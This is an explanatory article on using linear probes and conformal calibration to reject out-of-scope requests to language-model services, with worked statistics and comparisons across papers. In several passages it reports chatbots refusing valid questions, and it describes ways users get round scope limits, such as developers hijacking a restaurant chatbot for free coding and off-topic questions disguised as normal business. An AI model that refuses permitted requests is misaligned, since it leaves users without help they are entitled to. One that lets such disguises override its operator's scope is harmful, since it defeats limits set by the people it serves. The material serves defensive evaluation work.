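# Rejecting out-of-scope requests to language-model services with sequential conformal probing

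## What the gate does and what conformal calibration promises

Sequential conformal probing rejects requests that fall outside the purpose of a language-model service before the model writes an answer. A small classifier scores each request using the model's internal activations. The operator sets the score threshold for rejection using only valid requests. A running statistical test then checks whether a stream of requests draws more rejections than valid traffic should. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined these parts and named the method.

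The problem came up publicly in March 2026, when developers noticed that Pepper, the chatbot that takes food orders for the American restaurant chain Chipotle, would also answer programming questions and write Python code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* recounts that one developer later published a free coding tool that ran on Pepper. Chipotle then changed the service to block the tool. This was apparently its second fix, since CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), a trade report from 24 March, says the company had already stopped off-topic conversations by then.

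It is unclear how much the episode cost Chipotle. CX Foundation thought the company had risked significant sums, while a law professor told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect the company's costs. Neither article gives a figure.

Companies usually state a chatbot's purpose in its prompt, the written instructions that precede every conversation. Ian Jacobs, an analyst quoted by CX Foundation, advises them to enforce the limits in the product as well. A gate is a rule, separate from the conversation, that does this by accepting or rejecting each request before the model generates anything. Requests that the service exists to answer are in scope, and all others are out of scope. Research papers mostly call these groups "in-distribution" (IND or ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

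### From a request to a score

A language model first splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector based on that token and the ones before it, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. Li and colleagues use the last token's hidden state because it is the only one that can reflect the whole request. Llama 2 7B, the model they used for their main comparison, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

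To answer, the model converts the last token's vector at the top layer into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and goes through the layers again. One pass reads the request, and each token of the reply then takes roughly one more. A question about opening hours and its reply may come to two or three hundred tokens, while a small programming exercise can run past two thousand. A gate that rejects a request after the first pass saves all the later ones. The model must still run the first pass, at least up to the layer the gate reads. In Li and colleagues' timing test, that pass took 9.6 milliseconds, and the gate added 1.5% to it.

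The probe turns a hidden state into a score. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A higher score means the request looks more out of scope. Training sets the weights using examples of in-scope and out-of-scope requests, and leaves the language model unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used such linear probes in 2017 to measure how well each layer of a neural network separates classes of input. Researchers have since used them to extract information about truthfulness, uncertainty and geographical location from language models.

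A linear probe can separate two kinds of request only if a linear boundary divides their hidden states at the chosen layer. The gate also requires access to those hidden states. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has that access, but one that uses a model through an interface that returns only text would need the provider to build the gate.

### Two errors and a bound on one of them

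The gate rejects a request x when its score S(x) is greater than the threshold τ. Turning away a customer who asks whether the beans contain pork is a false rejection, and letting the Python exercise through is a false acceptance. With the probe fixed, a higher τ means fewer false rejections and more false acceptances.

Conformal calibration sets τ from in-scope requests alone, so it bounds the rate of false rejection but not the rate of false acceptance. For example, a probe that ignored the request and returned a random number could still be calibrated to reject about 5% of valid requests. It would meet its guarantee but be useless as a gate, because it would also reject only about 5% of out-of-scope requests.

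Real probes can come close to this. Li and colleagues calibrated linear probes to a 5% target on several kinds of traffic. When the in-scope requests were sentences from film reviews and the out-of-scope requests came from a translation dataset, the gate rejected nearly all of the out-of-scope requests. When both were banking questions, divided by what the customer wanted, a gate calibrated by the same procedure rejected 4% of the out-of-scope requests.

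The bound is attractive because it holds for any score fixed before calibration begins. The score can come from a good classifier or a poor one, and it need not behave like a probability.

### The rank argument

The bound comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that judge a new case by ranking its score among those of known cases. Laxhammar and Falkman (2011) used it in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* to flag unusual movements in surveillance data at a chosen false-alarm rate. Their *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (2015) reduced the computation with a version that scores a separate calibration set once, in advance. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) applied that version to language models specialised in medicine in *Polysemantic Dropout*. SCOPE followed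 a year later with a probe on hidden states and a test over a stream of requests.

The operator first holds back a calibration set of M in-scope requests that are not used to train the probe. The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the M calibration requests and a new in-scope request have the same joint distribution in any order. If someone shuffled all M + 1 requests and removed the dates, nothing about the requests would help you pick out the new one.

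Independent draws from the same traffic satisfy this assumption, but several common shortcuts break it. Test questions made up by staff differ from what customers type. Requests from March may differ from those in December, after the menu has changed. Reusing the probe's training examples for calibration also breaks the assumption, because the probe has learned to give those requests low scores, and a new request would tend to score higher simply because it is new.

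Suppose M = 19 and one new in-scope request arrives, giving 20 scores. At most one score can be strictly greater than all the others, and under exchangeability each request is equally likely to have it. These 20 equal probabilities add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1/20. If the gate rejects only scores above the largest calibration score, it therefore rejects a new in-scope request with probability at most 1/20, or 5%. If ties never occur, the probability is exactly 5%. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution and doesn't require a large calibration set.

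With 18 calibration scores, the same gate has a false-rejection probability of 1/19, about 5.3%, which exceeds a 5% target. Raising the threshold slightly above the largest score does not fix this, because no calibration request scored that high and there is no data on how many fewer in-scope requests the gate would reject. To guarantee a rate of at most 5% with 18 scores, the gate has to accept every request. In general, a target rate ε needs at least 1/ε − 1 calibration requests, which is 99 for a 1% target and 999 for 0.1%.

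Nineteen scores is the minimum, but a single odd request in a calibration set that small could push the threshold so high that the gate rejects almost nothing. With 199 scores, the gate can instead reject any request that scores above the tenth largest. A new in-scope request ranks among the top ten of 200 with probability 10/200, which is again 5%, and one extreme score affects the threshold much less.

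In either case the 5% is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an operator with an unlucky set can exceed the target systematically.

### The same rule as a p-value

Much of the literature states the rule through the conformal p-value, which expresses a new request's rank as a fraction:

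p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration scores greater than or equal to S(x)) / (M + 1)

If 3 of 19 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 4/20, or 0.2, and the request is not unusual. If none is, p is 1/20. Gupta and colleagues also count the scores at least as high as the new one, but Bates and colleagues use low scores to mark outliers, so the inequality in their formula is reversed.

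With 19 calibration scores and no ties, p for a new in-scope request is equally likely to be 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1. Rejecting when p is at most ε therefore rejects in-scope requests with probability at most ε. This is equivalent to the threshold rule. For ε = 0.05 and 19 scores, the gate rejects only when S(x) is above the largest calibration score. With 199 scores, it rejects when no more than nine of them are as high as S(x), so S(x) must be above the tenth largest.

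For any M, let k be ε(M + 1) rounded down. Then p(x) ≤ ε exactly when S(x) exceeds the k-th largest calibration score, and if k is zero the gate never rejects. With 18 scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, which is greater than 0.05, so the gate can't reject any request at ε = 0.05.

Papers treat boundary cases differently, which matters when the calibration set is small. Gupta and colleagues flag a request only when p is strictly below ε, so 19 scores reject nothing at 5% and the minimum becomes 20. Laxhammar and Falkman, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), break ties at random and count the new case as tied with itself. With 18 earlier scores, a new case more unusual than all of them gets a p-value drawn at random between 0 and 1/19. That value falls below 0.05 in 95% of draws, because 0.05 is 95% of 1/19. Randomisation therefore makes a 5% gate possible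 with 18 scores, but the same request may pass once and fail the next time, which a company would find hard to explain to a customer.

A p-value of 0.05 means that about 5% of in-scope requests would score at least as high as the request being tested. It does not mean that the request has a 5% chance of being in scope. That chance also depends on how many out-of-scope requests arrive and how they score, and the calibration set has no data on either.

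### Two meanings of "sequential"

The word "sequential" has appeared in this literature since 2011, with more than one meaning. One is the repeated testing of a single case. Laxhammar and Falkman score a ship's track repeatedly during the voyage, and each new test could raise a false alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate at ε, they use a score that can only rise as the track grows. A normal voyage can then trigger an alarm along the way only if its full track would also trigger one.

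The counterpart for a language model is to apply several probes to one request at different layers. If three probes each have a 5% false-rejection rate, and the gate rejects a request whenever any probe does, the combined rate can be as high as 15%. Gupta and colleagues test each request at layers 7, 15 and 22 and avoid this inflation by merging the three p-values into a single valid p-value. Their score would not suit a gate meant to save work, because it requires generating the answer repeatedly to measure what fraction of a layer's neurons can be switched off before the answer changes.

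SCOPE uses "sequential" in its other sense, to describe the stream of requests that one gate handles. Each request gets one score from one probe at one layer. A gate that works exactly as calibrated at 5% will still reject about 50 of every 1,000 valid requests, so the operator can learn very little from an isolated rejection but a good deal from a long run of them. Li and colleagues track these runs with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that rises with each rejection and falls with each acceptance.

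The running test does not change the gate's decision on any individual request. If Chipotle's chatbot had used such a gate, the test might have alerted the company that many programmers were using the chatbot, provided the probe gave their requests high scores. The e-process uses only the gate's decisions, so if the probe had scored Python exercises as low as burrito orders, the gate would have let them through and the test would not have raised an alert.

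## Defining the service's scope and dividing the data

Before training a probe or calibrating a threshold, someone has to label requests as in scope or out of scope using a written rule. Suppose a bank sets up an assistant for questions about card payments, and a customer writes that her card is missing. The bank has to decide whether lost cards are in scope. Although the message resembles those the assistant is meant to answer, and the model could probably reply sensibly, the bank may want a member of staff to freeze the card at once.

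No statistic can settle whether lost-card messages are in scope. If the calibration set includes them in their usual proportion, the 5% bound covers them together with the other messages. If the set leaves them out, the bound doesn't apply to them, and the gate accepts or rejects them depending on how the probe scores them. Calibration runs normally in both cases, so it doesn't reveal whether the bank chose the wrong definition.

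A bank that serves customers in Hindi must also include Hindi requests in its in-scope data, because a new Hindi request is not exchangeable with English ones.

### Writing the scope down

The Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures of proteins and other large molecules, has an assistant for scientists who submit structures. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) lists the messages the assistant accepts: questions about submission, validation reports, policies, data formats and structural biology methods, and general greetings. The assistant declines sales pitches, vendor registrations, job applications and spam. Greetings are easy to forget, and a probe trained only on technical questions might well score "good morning" as out of scope.

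Some on-topic questions have no answer in the help desk's documentation. The assistant is supposed to say so and refer the user elsewhere. A gate can enforce the list of topics, but it has no information about what the documentation contains.

Scope also does not depend on whether the model would answer correctly. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about configuring a clinical research platform. A request for a diagnosis is out of scope for this assistant even if the model would get the diagnosis right, because the answer could breach regulations or professional norms.

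Requests that mix permitted and forbidden content are harder to handle. For example, a shopper with diabetes might ask a shop's chatbot which lunch to buy, when the chatbot may describe products but not give personal medical advice. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 47.6% of 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one of the organisation's policies. Not all of these cases mix permitted and forbidden content, since a policy can also be a rule such as checking the customer's identity first. A gate makes one decision per request, so the written scope has to specify what happens to mixed requests. The sensible default is to let them through and have the model decline the forbidden part, because rejecting the whole message would also turn away a valid question.

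Written lists of allowed and forbidden topics can also be used to generate test requests. The framework in *Compass* (2026) does this automatically and includes borderline requests.

### Keeping the data apart

Li and colleagues divide the in-scope requests into 70% for fitting the probe, 10% for calibration and 20% for measuring false rejections. For the test with 5,000 film-review sentences, this gives 3,500, 500 and 1,000. They also train the probe on out-of-scope examples from a development source, using 70% of that source for fitting and 30% for choosing the layer. They set aside a separate stream until they have fixed the layer, the threshold and the settings of the running test.

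Each of these sets has one job, and reusing it causes a different problem:

- **In-scope fitting data reused for calibration.** A linear probe on Llama 2 7B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, enough to partly memorise 3,500 examples. Their low scores pull the threshold down, and the gate then rejects too many valid requests.
- **Calibration data reused for testing.** With 500 calibration requests and a 5% target, the threshold is the 25th largest score. Barring ties, exactly 24 of the 500 lie above it, so the measured rate would be 4.8% whether the probe was excellent or useless.
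- **Calibration data reused for choosing the layer.** An operator who tries 32 layers and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration set no longer has a score fixed in advance, so the bound doesn't apply.
- **In-scope test data reused for adjustments.** If the operator keeps changing the gate until the false-rejection rate on the test set looks good, that rate becomes too optimistic.
- **Out-of-scope fitting data reused for choosing the layer.** The comparison would favour layers at which the probe memorises well over layers at which it generalises.
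- **The development source reused as the final test.** The result would show how the gate handles kinds of request it has already met, when the operator also needs to know about new kinds.
- **The held-out stream read early.** The limit on false certificates holds only for a gate and test settings chosen in advance. Adjusting either after a look at the stream voids it.

Li and colleagues make one exception to this separation. They split the out-of-scope source between fitting the probe and choosing the layer, but use the same 70% of the in-scope data for both. The in-scope scores in the layer comparison therefore come from requests that the probe was trained to score low. This doesn't affect the false-rejection bound, since the calibration set is separate, but it could lead them to choose a worse layer. An operator with enough data can avoid the problem by reserving separate in-scope requests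 for choosing the layer.

Out-of-scope examples are kept away from the threshold even when the operator has them, because a threshold tuned to separate one collection of off-topic requests may fit the next one badly. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier that sorts customer requests and rejects unfamiliar ones, likewise trains with artificial and borrowed out-of-scope examples but sets its threshold using in-scope data only, to avoid leakage.

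The operator can change the 70/10/20 split, which requires many labeled requests when the target is strict. With 10% of the data going to calibration, the operator must label 990 in-scope requests to get the 99 that a 1% target needs, and 9,990 to get the 999 that a 0.1% target needs. A larger calibration share makes sense when the pool is small.

### The six test conditions

Li and colleagues use four in-scope datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment. 20 Newsgroups contains posts from online discussion groups, sorted by topic. CLINC150 contains short requests to a virtual assistant in areas such as travel and banking, sorted into 150 intents, or things the user wants done. Banking77 contains questions from bank customers, sorted into 77 intents.

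The out-of-scope material comes partly from the same datasets and partly from four others. RTE and MNLI contain sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. TREC contains factual questions, and WMT14 is a German–English translation dataset.

| Condition | In-scope data | Development source | Held-out stream | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | SST-2 | RTE | WMT14 | A very different task |
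| P2 | 20 Newsgroups | TREC | MNLI | Transfer to a new kind of out-of-scope text |
| P3 | CLINC150 travel | Related CLINC150 requests | CLINC150 banking | A neighbouring subject |
| P4 | 38 Banking77 intents | Training examples from the out-of-scope intents | The other 39 Banking77 intents | A fine boundary within one subject |
| P5 | The same 38 intents | 20 Newsgroups | 500 paraphrased Banking77 questions | New wording, same intent |
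| P6 | 5,000 SST-2 sentences | RTE | 5,000 other SST-2 sentences | False alarms on valid traffic |

P1 and P2 bear little resemblance to customer service requests. Film-review sentences differ from translation data in style as well as subject, so a probe could separate them without capturing anything like a service boundary. P3 and P4 are closer to the requests a company would receive.

P4 tests how fine a boundary the probe can find, but it does not test new kinds of request. The 38 and 39 intents make up all 77, so the development examples must come from the same 39 intents as the held-out stream. Li and colleagues use this one division of intents for all five random seeds, so the spread in their results doesn't show how much the results depend on which intents are in scope. Rashwan and colleagues test more divisions by sampling a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents as known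 and treating the rest as unknown, with ten seeds for each setting.

The correct decision on P5 depends on the service's scope. In P5, Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, reword Banking77 questions without changing what the customer wanted. Most banks would want to answer such questions, so every rejection would be a false rejection. But an operator who wants to keep out scripted traffic might use the gate to catch machine-written text, and would then count every acceptance as an error. The linear probe rejected 13% of the paraphrases, while a score based on distance from the in-scope requests rejected all of them, so either could be the better gate, depending on the scope. A bank that wants to answer paraphrases should add reworded questions to its in-scope data, because even 13% is well above the 5% target.

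### Models that refuse by themselves

A company could also skip the gate, write the scope into the prompt and rely on the model to refuse requests outside it. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. They wrote each assistant a prompt that set out its role, what it should and shouldn't answer, rules for resisting manipulation, and examples of correct refusals. For each assistant and language, they had 50 valid questions, which three annotators checked.

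The off-topic requests were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Lei and colleagues asked them plainly, then again after a language model had disguised them to resemble the assistant's normal business. They ran the test in English, Chinese and Hindi on 20 open-weight models, and in English on six closed models.

In English, open-weight models usually accepted valid questions but did not reliably refuse the rest. Llama-3.3 70B refused 70% of the plain off-topic questions and 4% of the disguised ones. Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of the plain questions but 29% of the disguised ones. Mistral 24B refused more of the disguised questions, at 76%, but also refused 27% of valid ones. The best closed models performed much better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of both kinds of off-topic question and accepted nearly every valid one. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least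 99% of both kinds and accepted 95% of valid questions.

One mistake also made later ones more likely. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B at first refused almost all plain off-topic questions, but it refused only 53% of them in the turn after it had answered a disguised one. A gate that scores each message without the earlier conversation would avoid this, but it would have trouble classifying follow-ups like "and the other one?".

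Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each of which adds an instruction after the user's message. Under the first, the model is to go back to its original prompt before responding, and under the second, it is to reduce the question to its minimal form first. The table shows the effect of the first remedy in English, in rounded percentages before and after.

| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
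|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 → 98 | 70 → 98 | 4 → 85 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85 → 86 | 82 → 100 | 24 → 97 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74 → 37 | 94 → 97 | 18 → 69 |
| GPT-5 | 99 → 98 | 98 → 99 | 63 → 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97 → 57 | 99 → 100 | 37 → 94 |

This is a large improvement for Llama and Qwen, with almost no drawback. Gemma and Flash-Lite mostly just refused more questions of every kind. The second remedy had a milder effect on Flash-Lite, which still accepted 82% of valid questions and refused 71% of disguised ones.

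*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off on a smaller sample of OffTopicEval. Its method compares the model's next-word scores under the company's prompt and under a generic one, then amplifies the difference. With Llama-3.1 8B, refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 18% to 61%, but acceptance of valid ones fell from 99% to 73%. The paper describes acceptance as stable, but it fell in all five models tested.

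Newer models handle simple rules well but often fail when a request combines several rules. Liu and colleagues gave models the policies of 30 simulated companies. Five models, including GPT-5.5, made errors on 2% to 4% of requests that involved one policy and on 16% to 49% of those that combined several. These figures cover all kinds of policy, not just off-topic refusal, and the researchers designed the combined requests to provoke failures. When they generated requests from the raw policies without trying to provoke failures, two test models failed on only 4%.

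A company that can retrain its model can also train it to stay in scope. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning was the most effective method when the training examples of irrelevant requests were varied. When the examples were less varied, a method called Circuit Breakers did quite well.

Instructions need no calibration data or access to hidden states, so they are the obvious place to start for a company using one of the strongest closed models. But they give no control over the false-rejection rate. Each change of wording shifts both kinds of error, and the operator can find out by how much only by testing. It is unclear whether instructions or the probe would catch more off-topic requests on the same traffic, because Li and colleagues compared their probe with other automatic scores but not with a model following a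 written scope, and none of P1 to P6 contains disguised requests.

### Collecting the calibration set

- Use real requests in their natural proportions, including typos and half-finished sentences, and label them according to the written scope. Include valid requests that an existing filter turned away.
- Pick one request at random from each conversation. Messages within a conversation resemble each other, so 200 messages from ten conversations tell you much less than 200 from separate ones. Always taking the opening message would leave out follow-up questions.
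- Keep all the messages from a conversation in the same split. Otherwise near-copies can end up in both the fitting data and the calibration set.
- Check that every group of users appears in its usual share, and record the group. Zhou likewise recommends test data that reflect the people and tasks a feature will actually support. An overall false-rejection rate of 5% could mean 1% for nine tenths of users and 41% for the rest.

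## Choosing the layer and the probe

After dividing the data, the operator chooses which layer's hidden states to use and what kind of probe will turn them into a single score for each request. The bound on false rejections holds for any choice, but a better score catches more out-of-scope requests at the same false-rejection rate.

### Selecting a layer

Li and colleagues pass each fitting request through the language model once and save the last token's hidden state at every layer. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 32 vectors per request. They then train a separate linear probe at each layer. If z(x) is the hidden state of request x at that layer, the probe's score is

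S(x) = σ(w · z(x) + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w holds the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Logistic regression fits w and b so that in-scope examples score near 0 and out-of-scope examples score near 1.

Li and colleagues compare the 32 probes by AUROC, the chance that a random out-of-scope request scores higher than a random in-scope one. Suppose three in-scope requests score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two out-of-scope requests score 0.4 and 0.9. The out-of-scope request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so it can be used before the operator sets one.

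Li and colleagues calculate AUROC on the development examples held out from fitting, pick the layer with the highest value, and freeze that layer and its probe.

The in-scope half of this comparison uses requests that the probe was trained on. Cross-validation removes this weakness without requiring more data. The operator splits the fitting data into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and rotates until every request has a score from a probe that never trained on it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects a layer this way and takes the earliest one that reaches the highest AUROC. This is a sensible tie-break because an earlier layer lets the gate reject a request before the model runs the later ones. Cross-validation is also fast. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which uses probes to detect false statements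 by a model, reports that scoring every layer takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor for 5,000 examples.

It is unclear how much the choice of layer contributes to SCOPE's results. Li and colleagues argue that the relevant information can become tangled near the end of the model, but they don't report results for the same linear probe at the final layer. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared layers on the related task of detecting malicious prompts. On datasets not used in training, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 82.3% of prompts correctly at layer 27 and 81.8% at the final layer (31). No layer was best for every dataset.

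### Which token to use

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Chat software adds fixed markers after the user's message, so "the last token" can mean the end of the message or the last marker. Fomin found that a probe caught 65% of one collection of harmful requests at the last marker and 43% at the end of the message. It caught 29% of a collection of malicious emails at the last marker and 71% at the end of the message. The operator should choose the position on development data, then use the same position for calibration and live traffic.

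Another option is to average the hidden states of all the tokens, but averaging can hide what is unusual about a request. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-dimensional vectors. Each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each abnormal text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), even though their tokens are easy to tell apart.

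Long inputs make this worse. If a customer pasted a long bank statement and added one line asking for a Python script, that line would barely change an average over thousands of tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. They got better results by scoring tokens separately and using the highest scores instead of an average.

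### A simpler probe

Li and colleagues also test a directional probe, which uses much less of the information in the examples. It takes the average hidden state of the in-scope examples, μ_in, and that of the out-of-scope examples, μ_out. The score is how far a request lies along the line from one average to the other:

s(x) = d · (z(x) − μ_in), with d = (μ_out − μ_in) / ‖μ_out − μ_in‖

The division makes d a unit vector. Li and colleagues then rescale the score with a function that preserves the order of requests. If the rescaling creates no ties, it changes neither the AUROC nor the calibrated gate's decisions, since both depend only on ranks.

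The directional probe is quick to fit because it needs only two averages, but it ignores how the examples spread around them. If in-scope requests vary a lot along d, an out-of-scope request can lie far along d without standing out. The full linear probe can give more weight to directions in which the two groups overlap less.

### Scores without out-of-scope examples

Both probes need out-of-scope examples for training. Several other scores need only in-scope ones, and the best known is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a hidden state lies from the in-scope average μ, relative to how much in-scope requests normally vary in that direction:

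S(x) = (z(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. A deviation of a given size adds more to the score in directions where valid requests differ less. Σ has no inverse here because 3,500 examples can't show variation in all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) solve this in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* by adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

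Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which in-scope requests vary most, and the score is a new request's distance from the flat space those directions span. A nearest-neighbour score is the request's distance to the closest in-scope examples. It can handle a scope made up of separate clusters, such as lost cards and exchange rates, even though a single average would fall between them.

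Output-based scores use the model's predictions for the next token. One score treats a request as unusual if the model gives a low probability to its most likely next token. The energy score combines the logits for all possible next tokens into one number. These scores are easy to obtain but only loosely related to scope, because a model may give a high probability to the first token of its answer even when the request is out of scope, such as a Python exercise sent to a banking assistant.

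### The comparison on Llama 2 7B

Li and colleagues compared these approaches on five kinds of in-scope traffic, using the same data splits for all of them. The table gives the AUROC for each. It also includes cosine, which is based on the angle between vectors instead of the distance.

| Score | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
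| Directional probe | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Cosine | 0.996 | 0.866 | 0.534 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Maximum probability | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
| Energy | 0.560 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.920 | 0.418 |

The linear probe does much better than the other methods on the three datasets that resemble customer service. On Banking77, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests would reject 18% of valid ones with the linear probe and 83% with Mahalanobis distance. On film reviews and newsgroup posts, where the out-of-scope text looks very different, Mahalanobis distance does about as well as the linear probe or slightly better. The cosine and energy results for Banking77 are identical to four decimal places on both measures, which may be a copying error.

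The comparison favours the linear probe in two ways. It was trained on out-of-scope examples, which the distance and output scores never use. It also used a selected layer, while Li and colleagues describe the standard detectors as using the final layer or the final output. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of the probe from that of the examples or the layer. The directional probe had both advantages but reached only 0.700 on Banking77, so some of the full linear probe's lead must come from its flexibility.

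### The same dataset, a very different result

In a second comparison, Li and colleagues applied several scores to the same selected layer and tested them on P1 to P6. On P6, which contains only valid traffic, every score had an AUROC close to 0.5, as it should. The table gives the AUROCs for P1 to P5.

| Score | P1, different task | P2, new kind of text | P3, neighbouring subject | P4, fine boundary | P5, paraphrases |
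|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| PCA | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Here Mahalanobis distance matches or beats the linear probe in every column. On P4, the linear probe does slightly worse than guessing. The five seeds gave almost the same value, so an unlucky split of the data does not explain this result.

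P4 consists of Banking77 questions, on which the linear probe scored 0.958 in the first comparison. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap. The first comparison used Llama 2 7B, but they don't specify which Banking77 requests counted as out of scope. For P4, they specify how the intents were divided but don't name the model.

P4, as described, draws its development examples and test requests from the same intents, so a linear probe should have classified the test requests fairly easily, and unrepresentative training examples don't seem to explain its result of 0.45. Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't train on out-of-scope examples, scored about the same both times, at 0.671 and 0.70. This suggests that the difference comes from how the linear probe was trained, not from how unusual the test requests were. The P4 probe may have trained on newsgroup posts, as the P5 probe did, which would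 explain its low score, but this is only a guess. The paper doesn't report the P4 probe's AUROC on its own development data, which might settle the question.

Newsgroup posts could produce such a result because a probe can distinguish them from card questions by length, tone and vocabulary. A mortgage question is short, polite and about banking, so the probe would give it a low score even if mortgages are out of scope. Among banking questions, the score would then vary for reasons mostly unrelated to scope, and the AUROC would be slightly above or below 0.5.

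P5 is the clearer case because its development examples are newsgroup posts, while its test requests are reworded banking questions. The linear probe hardly separates the reworded questions from the originals. Mahalanobis distance separates them perfectly because it responds to unusual variation in any direction, which is a drawback if the bank wants to answer reworded questions.

### Probes that learn to recognise the source

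Fomin's experiments show that development data can easily make a probe look better than it is. He trained linear probes using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When he held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

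A classifier trained on the hidden states could name the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. If all the emails in the training data are harmless, a probe can do well by treating anything that looks like an email as harmless, and it will then fail on malicious emails. The failures are hard to predict. When one dataset of attacks on AI agents was left out of training, the probe caught 99% of those attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy on unseen datasets by only 0.7 points.

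*False Sense of Security* (2025) found larger drops. Probes that distinguished malicious from harmless inputs with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

A trained probe can lose a lot of accuracy on new sources and still be the best option available. In Fomin's test on unseen datasets, the linear probe was 5.8 points more accurate than a Mahalanobis-distance baseline, so distances are not always the safer choice.

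This problem also affects layer selection. If the development source differs from valid traffic mainly in format, many layers will have an AUROC near 1, and the one selected may be the layer where format is easiest to detect. Using more varied out-of-scope examples should improve both the choice of layer and the probe. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes needed training data from diverse sources to generalize.

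### Larger models

Li and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used one easy pair of datasets, one pair of different tasks and one fine division within Banking77. AUROC generally rose with model size. The best layer stayed at roughly the same relative depth, so an operator moving to a larger model of the same family could start the search at that depth. This evidence is modest because it comes from only three models in one family.

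Barkley and colleagues found a similar trend for scores that use no out-of-scope examples. On CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.856, 0.867 and 0.903 on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They compared it with a more complex detector, a small neural network trained on the hidden states. On film reviews, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.939 against the network's 0.764 on the smallest model, but only 0.951 against 0.949 on the largest. If this pattern continues, the choice among such scores will matter less on larger models. They didn't test a probe trained on out-of-scope examples.

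The seven models in SCOPE's cross-model study are small open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Kramár and colleagues offer some evidence from a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes used a middle layer, and the best ones were about as accurate as prompted Gemini models at a small fraction of the cost. Google has since deployed probes based on this work to detect cyberattacks, but nobody has published a comparable test of service scope on a large commercial model.

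### Modelling only acceptable requests

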